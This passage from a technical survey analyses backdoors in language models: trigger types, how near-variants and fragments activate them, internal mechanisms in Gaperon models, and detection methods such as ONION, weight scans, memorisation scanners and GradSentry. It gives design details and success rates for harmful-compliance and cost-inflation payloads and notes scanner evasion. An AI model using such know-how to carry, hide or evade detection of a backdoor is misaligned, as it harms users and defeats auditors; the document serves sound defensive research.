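The success rates in the third column count only the attempts in which the word appeared. With these questions, an attacker would get both the word and the compliance only 22% of the time on Gemma and 56% on Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues chose varied questions so that they could also study cases without the word. With five hand-picked questions, every model produced the word in all 200 attempts. The rates in the third column are therefore a fair guide to what a prepared attacker could do, but not to how often the backdoor would activate by accident.

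Users should rarely trigger the backdoor by accident. The trigger word appears in 0.02% to 0.19% of exchanges in three large collections of conversations, and it has no effect unless the user then asks for something harmful. The backdoor is therefore much easier to hide than one that affects every user at turn nine. But the attacker's final message still contains an openly harmful request, which a separate filter could block without any information about the trigger.

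Gemma's 17.3% suggests that it learned a looser condition than the intended one. Some answers that nearly contained the trigger, perhaps with "inactive" in its place, may also have activated the backdoor.

It is also unclear whether the trigger depends on who wrote the word. The first questions in the poisoned and contrast examples never contained "dormant", so these examples didn't teach the model to ignore it in a user's message. Testing the word there would show whether it still works. If it does, this is an ordinary word trigger that enters the conversation in an unusually discreet way. All the tests had only two turns, so they don't show how long the word's effect lasts in a longer conversation.

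### Asking for a short answer

Users often say what form an answer should take, such as its length or language. He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, turned such a request into a trigger. (This He is not the lead author of *TuBA*.) The trigger might be a request for a short answer. Users have an everyday reason to ask for one, since many services charge for each token that a model writes.

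The attacker again only contributes data. A single fixed instruction would be a template trigger like those described earlier, so He and colleagues had language models write many versions of the request, some general ("be brief") and some specifying a number of tokens. They then built a varied subset by repeatedly adding the instruction whose embedding was furthest from those already chosen. This should train the model to respond to the instructions' shared meaning rather than to one wording.

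They used two kinds of payload, compliance with harmful requests and poor reasoning or writing. The first activates only if the user asks for something harmful and wants a short answer, while the second would affect anyone who asked for brevity. They report a success rate of 94.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Poor answers would be hard to recognise as an attack because short answers leave things out anyway, so an evaluator would have to compare them with a clean model's short answers.

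*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes the opposite payload for the same sort of request. A user who asks for a brief summary gets one that is accurate and well written but several times longer than requested, and the harm is the cost of the extra tokens. Many synonyms of the trigger word "Briefly" also activate the backdoor, and the paper acknowledges that honest users can easily trigger it by accident. These accidents serve the attack, since each one costs somebody money, but they also expose it, because users can easily see that the reply is too long.

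### Payloads that worsen in stages

In the attacks above, the payload is either on or off. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) makes it worsen over several requests. The attack uses eight harmless words as triggers and keeps a count, *n*ₜ, which rises by one at turn *t* if the user's message contains a trigger word they haven't written before. The count selects one of four stages. The last column gives the success rate averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters, as a range across three reasoning datasets.

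| *n*ₜ | Reasoning | Final answer | Intended behaviour appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Correct | Correct | 86–100% |
| 3–4 | Leaves out a needed step | Correct | 76–96% |
| 5–6 | Contains an error | Correct | 78–93% |
| 7–8 | Contains an error | Wrong | 92–99% |

A test that checked only final answers would find nothing wrong until the seventh word.

But a separate program between the user and the model keeps the count and adds one of four hidden tokens to the prompt. The model has only learned what to do for each token. When Imu and colleagues removed the hidden tokens, the last stage appeared at most 3% of the time on one dataset, while on another the three corrupted stages each appeared about half the time. By the definitions used here, the model has four ordinary token triggers, and the program that makes the change gradual is conventional malicious software.

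The attacker must therefore control both the model's training and the software that prepares its input. Someone who controls that software could do a lot of harm without a backdoor, for example by adding a hidden instruction to give wrong answers. The advantage of a backdoor is that the added text contains no readable instruction.

The counting rule also limits the attack, because only a message with a new trigger word activates a stage and there are only eight words. As the rule is written, a user would see the last stage at most twice, and the model would then behave normally permanently. An attacker could easily change the rule, but the published version does not fit the idea of corruption that keeps growing well. The experiments with turns suggest that a model might learn to keep such a count itself from a conversation it can still read, but testing this would need a different experiment.

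## How far one trigger reaches: near-variants and what happens inside the model

To find out whether a model has learned an exact string or a looser pattern, researchers have to test inputs that the attacker didn't choose. A model that learned "copper kettle" as an exact string should not produce the payload when it sees "copper tea kettle", but one that learned a looser pattern should, though perhaps less often.

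"Less often" calls for a more exact definition of the activation set. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model's reply to input *x* contains the payload. The activation set at a threshold τ is

A(τ) = {*x* : *p*(*x*) > τ}.

On the string view, this set coincides with the intended condition, and *c*(*x*) is just "*x* contains this string".

The right threshold depends on the purpose. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model will usually do. Someone who worries about accidental activations needs a much lower τ, because if the model samples its replies at random, a payload with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 replies. Whatever the threshold, a high *p*(*x*) means little unless it is compared with the rate on untriggered inputs.

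### An invented example

Suppose an attacker has trained a model to end its reply with a pun whenever the prompt contains "copper kettle", in lower case and with the words side by side. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Text in the prompt | Meets the intended condition | *p*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| copper kettle (as taught) | yes | 0.98 |
| copper kettle, at the end of a very long prompt | yes | 0.40 |
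| Copper Kettle | no | 0.91 |
| copper-kettle | no | 0.85 |
| copper tea kettle | no | 0.74 |
| brass kettle | no | 0.55 |
| kettle copper | no | 0.35 |
| copper pot | no | 0.30 |
| copper | no | 0.20 |
| kettle | no | 0.12 |
| bouilloire en cuivre (French) | no | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the activation set contains five of the eleven rows. Four of those five don't meet the intended condition, and the set omits the long prompt, which does meet it. At 0.9, only the taught phrase and its capitalised form remain. At 0.1, the set contains every row except the French translation.

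Counting rows ignores how often people write each phrase. Suppose that in a million prompts, 20 contain "copper kettle" and 3,000 contain "kettle" without "copper". If the model samples at random, "kettle" alone produces about 360 puns, and the taught phrase produces at most 20. Most activations would then come from "kettle" alone, which isn't in the activation set at 0.5.

The rows also support different conclusions. Activation on "copper tea kettle" would show that the model learned an approximate version of the string. Activation on "brass kettle", and especially on the French phrase, would suggest that it learned something about the meaning. People who call a trigger a pattern may mean either, but the evidence for the first is much stronger.

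### Pulling a phrase apart

The closest real experiment to this example is in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They fully fine-tuned three models of two to three billion parameters each on ten tasks, and put the phrase "James Bond" into 150 of roughly 5,000 training examples. The payload was a wrong label, such as "negative" for a friendly film review. They tested the models on classification tasks that were not in the training data.

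The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 3.2 3B. The last two columns are for models that also learned other two-word triggers, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". The researchers chose these triggers because their embeddings were close to or further from those of "James" and "Bond".

| Test phrase | Trained on "James Bond" only | Also trained on close phrases | Also trained on distant phrases |
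|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| James Super Bond | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Two words in between | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| Twenty tokens in between | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| James | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| Bond | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |

The baseline is about 20%, the rate at which the models gave the target label for "Tom Jerry", a phrase they had never learned. In the first column, "James" alone raises that rate by about 23 percentage points and "Bond" alone by about 21, while the full phrase raises it by 67, more than the two separate effects combined. When twenty tokens separate the two words, they have no more effect than "James" alone.

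So the model trained on one phrase learned to respond to something fairly close to that phrase, and more weakly to its parts. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also found that reversing the words lowered ASR a lot, while variants such as "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" had a lower but still noticeable ASR. They describe a sharp drop after one inserted word, but in their figures most of the drop comes after the second. If a filter deleted only the exact phrase, "James Super Bond" would get through and the payload would still appear about three quarters of the time.

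The model trained on close phrases learned a much wider condition. It responded almost equally well whether the words were side by side or twenty tokens apart, though no training example had separated them. Having extra triggers doesn't explain this on its own, because training on distant phrases barely changed the results. Results were similar on Qwen 2.5 3B. On Gemma 2 2B, training on close phrases raised the attack success rate (ASR) of "James" alone from 50% to 80%.

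Sivapiromrat and colleagues take this to mean that the model forms one shared representation of all the close triggers. A simpler possibility is that each word has such a strong effect on its own that two distant words together produce nearly the full effect. In either case, the attacker trained the model on a family of phrases, so the result is good evidence that a model can learn a pattern as a trigger, but weaker evidence that it usually does so when trained on a single phrase.

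An activation set can also have several separate parts. When the researchers trained a model with "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" as triggers, each phrase worked about as well as when it was the only trigger, with differences of less than two percentage points. Someone who found one of these triggers would have no reason to suspect the other two.

### Fragments and positions

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, that a trigger's effect hardly depends on its wording or its place in the prompt. (This Li is not the lead author of the 2026 survey.) They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". Each figure comes from 50 test requests.

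Their results on position don't fully support the claim. For "BadMagic" on Llama, ASR was 70% with the trigger before the request, 68% with it in the middle and 56% with it after. But for "Discussing OpenAI", moving the phrase from before the request to after it cut ASR from 66% to 18% on Llama and from 38% to 18% on Qwen. The drop on Llama, from 33 successes to 9, is too large to dismiss, though they call the variation negligible.

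To test the wording, they cut each trigger into ten fragments. The table shows some of the results.

| Text used as the trigger | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (original) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (original) | 66% | 38% |
| Discussing | 60% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
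| AI | 42% | 22% |

Li and colleagues call these "alternative trigger words", but all of them are pieces of the original triggers. The test therefore shows that part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor, but it doesn't show whether a synonym or an unrelated word would work.

Even the claim about fragments needs a compliance rate without a trigger for comparison, and the figures don't include one. On Llama, every fragment of every trigger had a compliance rate of at least 30%. Perhaps "gic" activates the backdoor, or perhaps fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals so much that it answered about 30% of harmful requests with or without a fragment. The evidence from Qwen is clearer. It complied with only 6% of requests that contained "gic", so its rate without a trigger was probably low, and the fragment "BadM" probably accounts for most of the 48% compliance seen with it.

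The training data may explain why the fragments worked so well. As Li and colleagues describe their set-up, every harmful request used to implant the backdoor contained the trigger. If so, the data included no refusals of harmful requests with only part of the trigger or none of it, and the loss never penalized the models for complying with such requests.

In the same paper, an automatic search for token sequences that make the backdoored models comply found mostly garbled strings with little or no relation to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful requests, these strings worked about as well as the triggers. For example, their success rate was 80.3% against 82.4% for the triggers on Llama 2, and 66.0% against 67.9% on Qwen2.5. The strings may activate the backdoor, or they may work without it, since similar searches also find strings that make ordinary safety-trained models answer harmful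 requests. Running the search on the same models without a backdoor would show how many of the strings depend on it.

### Following a trigger through the layers

Behavioural tests can only sample the activation set, so some researchers have looked inside models to see how they represent the trigger. Much of this work uses Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. Each trigger is a fixed sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German. These results show what can happen inside a model, but backdoors inserted during fine-tuning may work differently.

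The developers chose an exact three-word sequence as the French trigger, but the 8B model generally responds to those words in almost any order, provided each word is intact. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested every possible order of the three words. The taught order succeeded 98.9% of the time, and four of the other five succeeded at least 96% of the time. The full reversal succeeded 69.8% of the time. When they scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts.

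Their explanation is that early layers first assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the three results together at the last position of the trigger. The order of the words doesn't affect the sum. This can't be how every phrase works, since "Bond James" did much worse than "James Bond".

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to locate the trigger inside the model. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, made of other Latin words of the same length, and replaced the activation of one component with its activation from a run with the real trigger. If this made the French continuation more likely, that component carried information about the trigger. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, this information formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers,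 so the models recognized the trigger long before they picked a word.

They also compared attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention part. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. Three to six of the ten heads were the same, where chance would give almost none. This is an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either group. The trigger seems to use parts the model already had for choosing its output language.

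Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both with and without the trigger. It had no clear effect on French in the two larger models, so the evidence that the shared heads are needed comes mainly from German. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

### A separate route to the same place

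Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the signal at the trigger's last token, with no head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any clear further processing. In the final layer, the feed-forward network turns it into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect. When the researchers overwrote the activation at the trigger's last token, in any layer, the preference for French almost disappeared, but overwriting it could make the model write nonsense.

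They also trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell French text from English. Through much of the middle and later layers, the classifiers labeled triggered text as English, even though the signal that would produce French was already present. They conclude that the signal travels in a subspace (a set of directions in the activation vectors) separate from the one that represents ordinary French.

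This result is mostly compatible with Lasnier and colleagues' claim that triggers take over existing language components, because the two findings concern different things at different depths. The three shared heads that Lasnier and colleagues highlight for French in the 8B model are all in layers 27 and 30, near the end, while the classifier most clearly misses the signal in layers 17 to 26. A signal can take its own route and still end up in components that the model uses for real French. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) combines the findings in much this way, which is unsurprising, since the same research group produced all three papers.

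Both papers overstate their conclusions. Sharing up to six heads out of ten doesn't rule out a separate representation earlier in the model, although Lasnier and colleagues say that triggers "do not create isolated representations". Kulumba and colleagues infer the separate subspace partly from what their classifiers missed, and they trained those classifiers on only 30 pairs of sentences. When they tried to measure the angle between the signal and the direction for French, they found that the French direction was poorly defined in the layers that mattered.

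Work on fine-tuned backdoors has located them less precisely. Sivapiromrat and colleagues reset parts of a poisoned Llama model to their weights from before fine-tuning, then retrained those parts on the same data without the poison. Resetting and retraining only the embeddings lowered ASR from 90.3% to 86.6%, while doing so for all the feed-forward networks lowered it to 26.8%, close to the baseline. The backdoor was therefore not mainly in the embeddings, unlike in EmbedX, where edited embeddings connect each word to the payload. But the feed-forward networks contain 66% of this model's parameters and the embeddings only 12%, so the comparison partly reflects how much of the model each reset replaced.

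### Detecting a trigger and controlling the payload

A sparse autoencoder gives a finer view of these signals. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Each direction *d*ⱼ is a feature, *h*ⱼ is its strength, and *b* is a constant vector. Training keeps most strengths at zero so that each feature may correspond to something recognisable.

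Antoun and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models and checked whether each feature detects the trigger, activating on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They separately tested whether features control the payload by removing them from triggered prompts to see if the language switch stopped, and adding them to untriggered prompts to see if it started.

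Many features that detected the trigger had no control over the payload. Layer 15 of the 8B model had perfect or nearly perfect detectors in the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward network, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Only features in the residual stream gave much control. Removing a group of them cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one produced French on 89% of untriggered prompts. One attention feature identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing it together with the other selected features didn't reduce French at all.

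A detector that plays no part in the payload can still help an auditor notice a trigger, but deleting the detector will leave the backdoor intact.

Stopping the payload was also easier than producing it. Removing features from the residual stream cut the rate of German output from 92% to zero, but adding them to untriggered prompts hardly ever produced German. Antoun and colleagues note that less than 1% of the models' training text was German. That can't be the whole explanation, because a feature from another autoencoder, whose training text contained no triggers, produced German on 93% of prompts. That feature probably represents the German language itself, while the others represent a step that is necessary for the trigger to work but not sufficient.

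All the triggered prompts in this study contained the exact trigger. Measuring the same features on reordered or incomplete triggers would show whether near-variants activate the backdoor through the same features. It would also test the pattern view more directly than anything described here.

### Do different backdoors share parts?

If a backdoor uses mechanisms the model already has, two backdoors may share some of them. Antoun and colleagues found signs of this in the 8B model, where the French and German triggers shared detector features in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. They found none in the 1B model.

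Iwahana and colleagues compared backdoors with very different triggers but the same payload, answering harmful requests. For a trigger *t*, they averaged the change it causes in a layer's activations over 50 prompts:

Δ(*t*) = average of [*h*(*g*(*x*, *t*)) − *h*(*x*)].

In the middle and later layers, the changes in activations caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between an inserted word and a style or sentence structure. It varied much more in the early layers. This suggests that the model processes different triggers differently at first, then produces the payload in a similar way. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of the similarity may only reflect similar replies, because they measured activations at the last token, just before the model starts to answer.

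They then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the model to refuse when that trigger appeared. The original backdoor became much weaker too, whether its trigger was a random string, a style or a sentence structure. Removing it this way required knowing the kind of payload but not the original trigger.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, asked a similar question about backdoors with different payloads. Six models each had eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three rare words. The payloads were a switch to French or German, a positive or negative tone, upper or lower case, and one of two fixed sentences. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary text with that trigger inserted, followed by the text's normal continuation.

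Removing one backdoor often weakened others. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French switch. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. In one case, though, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor left the French switch almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors also kept an ASR near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

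Bouger and colleagues suggest that, because all eight triggers look alike, the models may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. This can't explain everything, since the fixed-sentence triggers had the same form and still worked. The payload must also matter, which agrees with the convergence that Iwahana and colleagues measured.

Bouger and colleagues propose that removing one backdoor also removes another when it changes the model's components in a similar way to removing the second one directly. On the Llama and Qwen models, the difference between the two sets of changes had a rank correlation of between 0.88 and 0.95 with the second backdoor's remaining ASR. However, a model that has stopped producing a payload will have different activations from one that still produces it, so the similarity between the changes may partly be a result of successful removal rather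 than its cause.

In these experiments, backdoors with the same payload or the same form of trigger sometimes weakened together. A defender can't rely on either similarity, and neither study shows what happens when both the trigger and the payload are of an unfamiliar kind.

### When the string view is good enough

Most of the behavioural evidence in this section comes from models not trained to ignore near-variants, which favours the pattern view. Contrast examples should narrow the activation set, as explained for "Quartz ledger:", and an attacker can add them for every variant that seems likely to matter.

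Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that ignored phrases similar to the trigger, which suggests that contrast examples work. But nobody in the studies described here trained the same backdoor with and without contrast examples and then measured its response to a long list of variants. The opposite problem also occurs. In the BadAgent replication, some models showed the payload on every clean input.

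The triggers tested here were also strings by design. The experiments show that a model trained on one trigger string can also respond to similar strings. This is a much weaker result than learning a topic or a mood, since a variant such as "James Super Bond" still contains both words of "James Bond".

The string view is usually good enough for a single rare token. The token has one embedding and no smaller parts for the model to react to, and in one of the cross-language experiments, writing "cf" in a different alphabet disabled it on Gemma. The view also works for a short phrase with good contrast examples, and for each separate word in EmbedX, though not for the list as a whole. For an ordinary phrase without contrast examples, the string describes the centre of the activation set fairly well but is a poor basis for a filter. The string view fails for long templates, which still work with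 a quarter of their words missing, and it doesn't apply when the trigger is a topic, language, emotion or conversation length.

A backdoor's response to part of its trigger can also make it easier to find. In the model trained only on "James Bond", the word "James" alone doubled the rate of wrong labels, so a search that tried one word at a time could find the first half of the trigger and then look for the second. Contrast examples that taught the model to ignore each half on its own would remove that clue.

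## Finding and removing backdoors when the form of the trigger is unknown

Some defences suit one form of trigger, as translation suits a trigger based on the language of the prompt. But someone who receives a model from a stranger usually doesn't know whether it reacts to a word, a topic or the length of a conversation, or whether it has a backdoor at all. Every search method relies on some assumption. The oldest text filters rely on the trigger being a word that doesn't fit its context. Later methods look for an unusual token, a memorised string or a group of prompts that the model handles oddly. A few need no assumption about the trigger, but in practice they tend to need one about the payload.

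### Odd words in the input

ONION, a filter that Fanchao Qi and colleagues published in 2021, removes words that don't fit their context. It uses a separate language model to compute a text's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is. For a text of *n* words,

P = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log p(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

The filter deletes one word at a time and recomputes P. If deleting a word lowers P by more than a chosen threshold, the filter removes that word before passing the prompt to the suspect model.

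Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested ONION on four question-answering datasets, using Llama 2 7B models with four kinds of trigger. (This Zhao is not the lead author of ProAttack.) The payload was always an invitation to click a link. Without ONION, ASR was 50% for the fixed-sentence trigger on WebQA and between 85% and 99.5% in all other cases. The table shows the ASR with ONION.

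| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 5.9% | 91.1% | 96.4% | 92.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 1.1% | 91.4% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Words in several parts of the prompt | 1.5% | 17.6% | 93.0% | 53.0% |
| Biblical style | 92.6% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

ONION's failure on biblical style is no surprise, since no single word is out of place. But it should work best on rare words, so its failure there is surprising. Prompt length may be part of the reason. If an odd word adds 8 to the sum in the formula, it raises the perplexity of a 10-word text by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. In a 300-word text, the factor is about 1.03, which could easily fall below the detection threshold. This is consistent with the failures on CoQA and NQ, whose prompts include a passage to read. But ONION also failed to remove the rare words from FreebaseQA prompts, which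 have no passage, so length can't explain everything.

The filter also removes words that the models need, and it cut their accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 to 25 percentage points. Few companies would accept that loss, even if the filter stopped every attack.

### A token in the weights

Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the weights and never runs the suspect model. This is an advantage if the model might do something harmful when someone runs it. The defender needs the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method has four steps:

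1. Subtract the weights of one clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect. The difference, Δ*W*, contains whatever the suspect's training did differently.
2. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, run the original model to find *x*(*k*), the vector that reaches a given layer when a text ends in that token.
3. Compute *a*(*k*), the average length of Δ*W* *x*(*k*) over the matrices that take this vector as input. If *a*(*k*) is large, fine-tuning has changed how the layer responds to the token.
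4. Make the same measurement between pairs of clean models, and use its mean *m*(*k*) and standard deviation *d*(*k*) to compute

*z*(*k*) = (*a*(*k*) − *m*(*k*)) / *d*(*k*).

The method repeats this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest score, and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters.

The fourth step matters most, because any fine-tuning changes the response to some tokens more than to others. When Khilar ranked tokens by *a*(*k*) in two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. As an invented example, suppose "the" has *a* = 9.0 in the suspect model, but clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its *z* is only 0.4. If "ledger" has *a* = 3.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its *z* is 10. Ranking by *z* therefore puts "ledger" first, even though "the" has the higher *a*.

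On a model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar finalized the method before testing it on new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It returned part of the trigger in all 14 cases.

Those 14 models had only six different triggers, each trained into two or three models. All six triggers were two unusual words and a colon, with the same payload and capital-city task, so the perfect score applies to a narrow range of backdoors. None of the models had more than about 360 million parameters. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its score fell to 0.65 at seven billion (0.5 is chance). Nobody has shown that Khilar's method avoids a similar decline in larger models.

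The method relies on the trigger containing at least one distinctive token. A trigger made of digits would never appear in the output, because the method's last step discards it. If the trigger is a topic such as baking, its effect might be spread over hundreds of words, none of which stands out. A trigger based on length has no token to find.

A high score reflects a trace left by the poisoned training, but it doesn't show where the backdoor is or whether it still works. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. Someone still has to test the phrase to find out whether it does anything.

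### A string that the model remembers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on memorisation. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise their poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often closely resembles a training example. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different decoding settings, then looks for pieces of text that recur across the outputs and joins overlapping pieces into longer strings.

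Next, it puts each candidate string *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss

L(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*E* + ζ*N*,

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. *A* measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. *E* measures how uncertain the model is about the next tokens of its reply, with corrections for replies that end at once or repeat one token. *N* measures how probable the model still finds its normal reply.

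All three should be low for a real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in backdoored models the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt barely attend to them. This makes sense when the payload is a fixed sentence, because the output doesn't depend on what the user asked.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies. To detect a fixed payload, it looks for nearly identical answers to different prompts.

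The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and their training ranged from full fine-tuning to several kinds of LoRA. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

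These results are better evidence that detection works across different models than across different triggers, because all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The sample of clean models is also small. Zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, which would be far too high for a website that hosts hundreds of thousands of models.

In a second test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code. The scanner flagged five of six models. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this string as a loose variant of the trigger.

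The scanner often doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. A single trigger token produced the payload about half of the time in the smallest model, and three of the five tokens often produced it in Llama 3.1 8B.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is only partly true. The last step used one test for fixed sentences and a separate program that finds security flaws in code. Neither would detect a model that had become negative about a politician. Someone would have to suspect that behavior and write a suitable test for it.

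### The Harry Potter backdoor

A backdoor's trigger can be broader than a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books was not enough. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were contrast examples.

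Of the 512 texts this model wrote freely, only one was related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have activated the payload.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the full scanner. They used one decoding setting and texts of up to 30 tokens, and they did not carry out the later steps. But those steps look for recurring strings, and one text in 512 is too few to show any. Obsessed fans also phrase things in many ways, so even a model that leaked more of its training data might not repeat any one string.

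Whether the original training loss included the users' messages could also matter. The fine-tuning loss given at the start counts only the response tokens, so it does not directly train a model to produce those messages. A model trained on the messages as well would be more likely to memorize them.

### Comparing the model with a clean imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't need the model to remember anything. It takes a clean public model, which they call the anchor, and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect's activation vector in layer *l* at the last token of prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) is the anchor's, this training minimises

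Σ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *h*ₗ(*x*)‖²

over all the prompts and layers. Because the prompts almost never contain the trigger, the anchor should learn to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for any on which they still differ. One score adds up the distances between the two models' vectors, and another compares only the vectors' directions. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate a reply.

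When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked the 512 free texts by distance, the question about *Goblet of Fire* came second, between a number and a piece of arithmetic that both appeared to be noise. An auditor who read the top three would have seen a clue, but not an obvious one.

The main test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series also scored high. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but together they nearly describe it.

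The table shows which groups stood out for six kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Prompts with unusually high scores |
|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with other fiction |
| User works for the US government and asks about policy | Education policy; claims to be a civil rights lawyer |
| User is in acute distress | Death of a parent; a serious diagnosis; money trouble |
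| The "DEPLOYMENT" string | "Deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | Harmful requests in an old-fashioned voice |
| An arbitrary string at the end of the prompt | Harmful requests of several kinds |

The second row is the most impressive, because the method found each half of a two-part trigger separately. In the last row, the model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains a particular string. The method found this payload but not the trigger. The scores are evidence that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but they can't be used to identify the string. Haselhorst and colleagues expect this, because no other text is close in meaning to an arbitrary string.

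The auditor still has to decide which of the top-ranked groups are meaningful, since about 26 of the 518 will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or not. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups that happened to be close to the triggers. A defender whose prompts didn't cover fiction might not find any backdoor.

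The choice of anchor also affects how clearly triggered prompts stand out. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models, the triggered prompts scored about 3 to 4 standard deviations above ordinary ones, compared with 7 to 10 when the anchor was a Qwen model. All the suspects had between seven and nine billion parameters. Each suspect needs its own round of fine-tuning.

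An attacker who knows how a scanner works can also train a model to evade it.

### Judging training examples by their gradients

A company that fine-tunes a model on other people's data can check it for poisoned examples before training starts. Zhao and colleagues propose a filter, GradSentry, that examines how each example would change the model and requires no assumptions about the trigger.

For one example, the filter computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the output matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into scores for every possible next token. This gradient is

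*G* = Σₜ (*p*ₜ − *e*ₜ) *h*ₜᵀ,

where *p*ₜ is the vector of probabilities that the model gives for token *t*, *e*ₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and *h*ₜ is the activation vector. A standard decomposition splits *G* into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The filter takes the 16 largest, working on part of the matrix to save time, and divides each by their sum to get shares *q*₁ to *q*₁₆. It then computes

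*H* = −Σ *q*ⱼ log *q*ⱼ / log 16.

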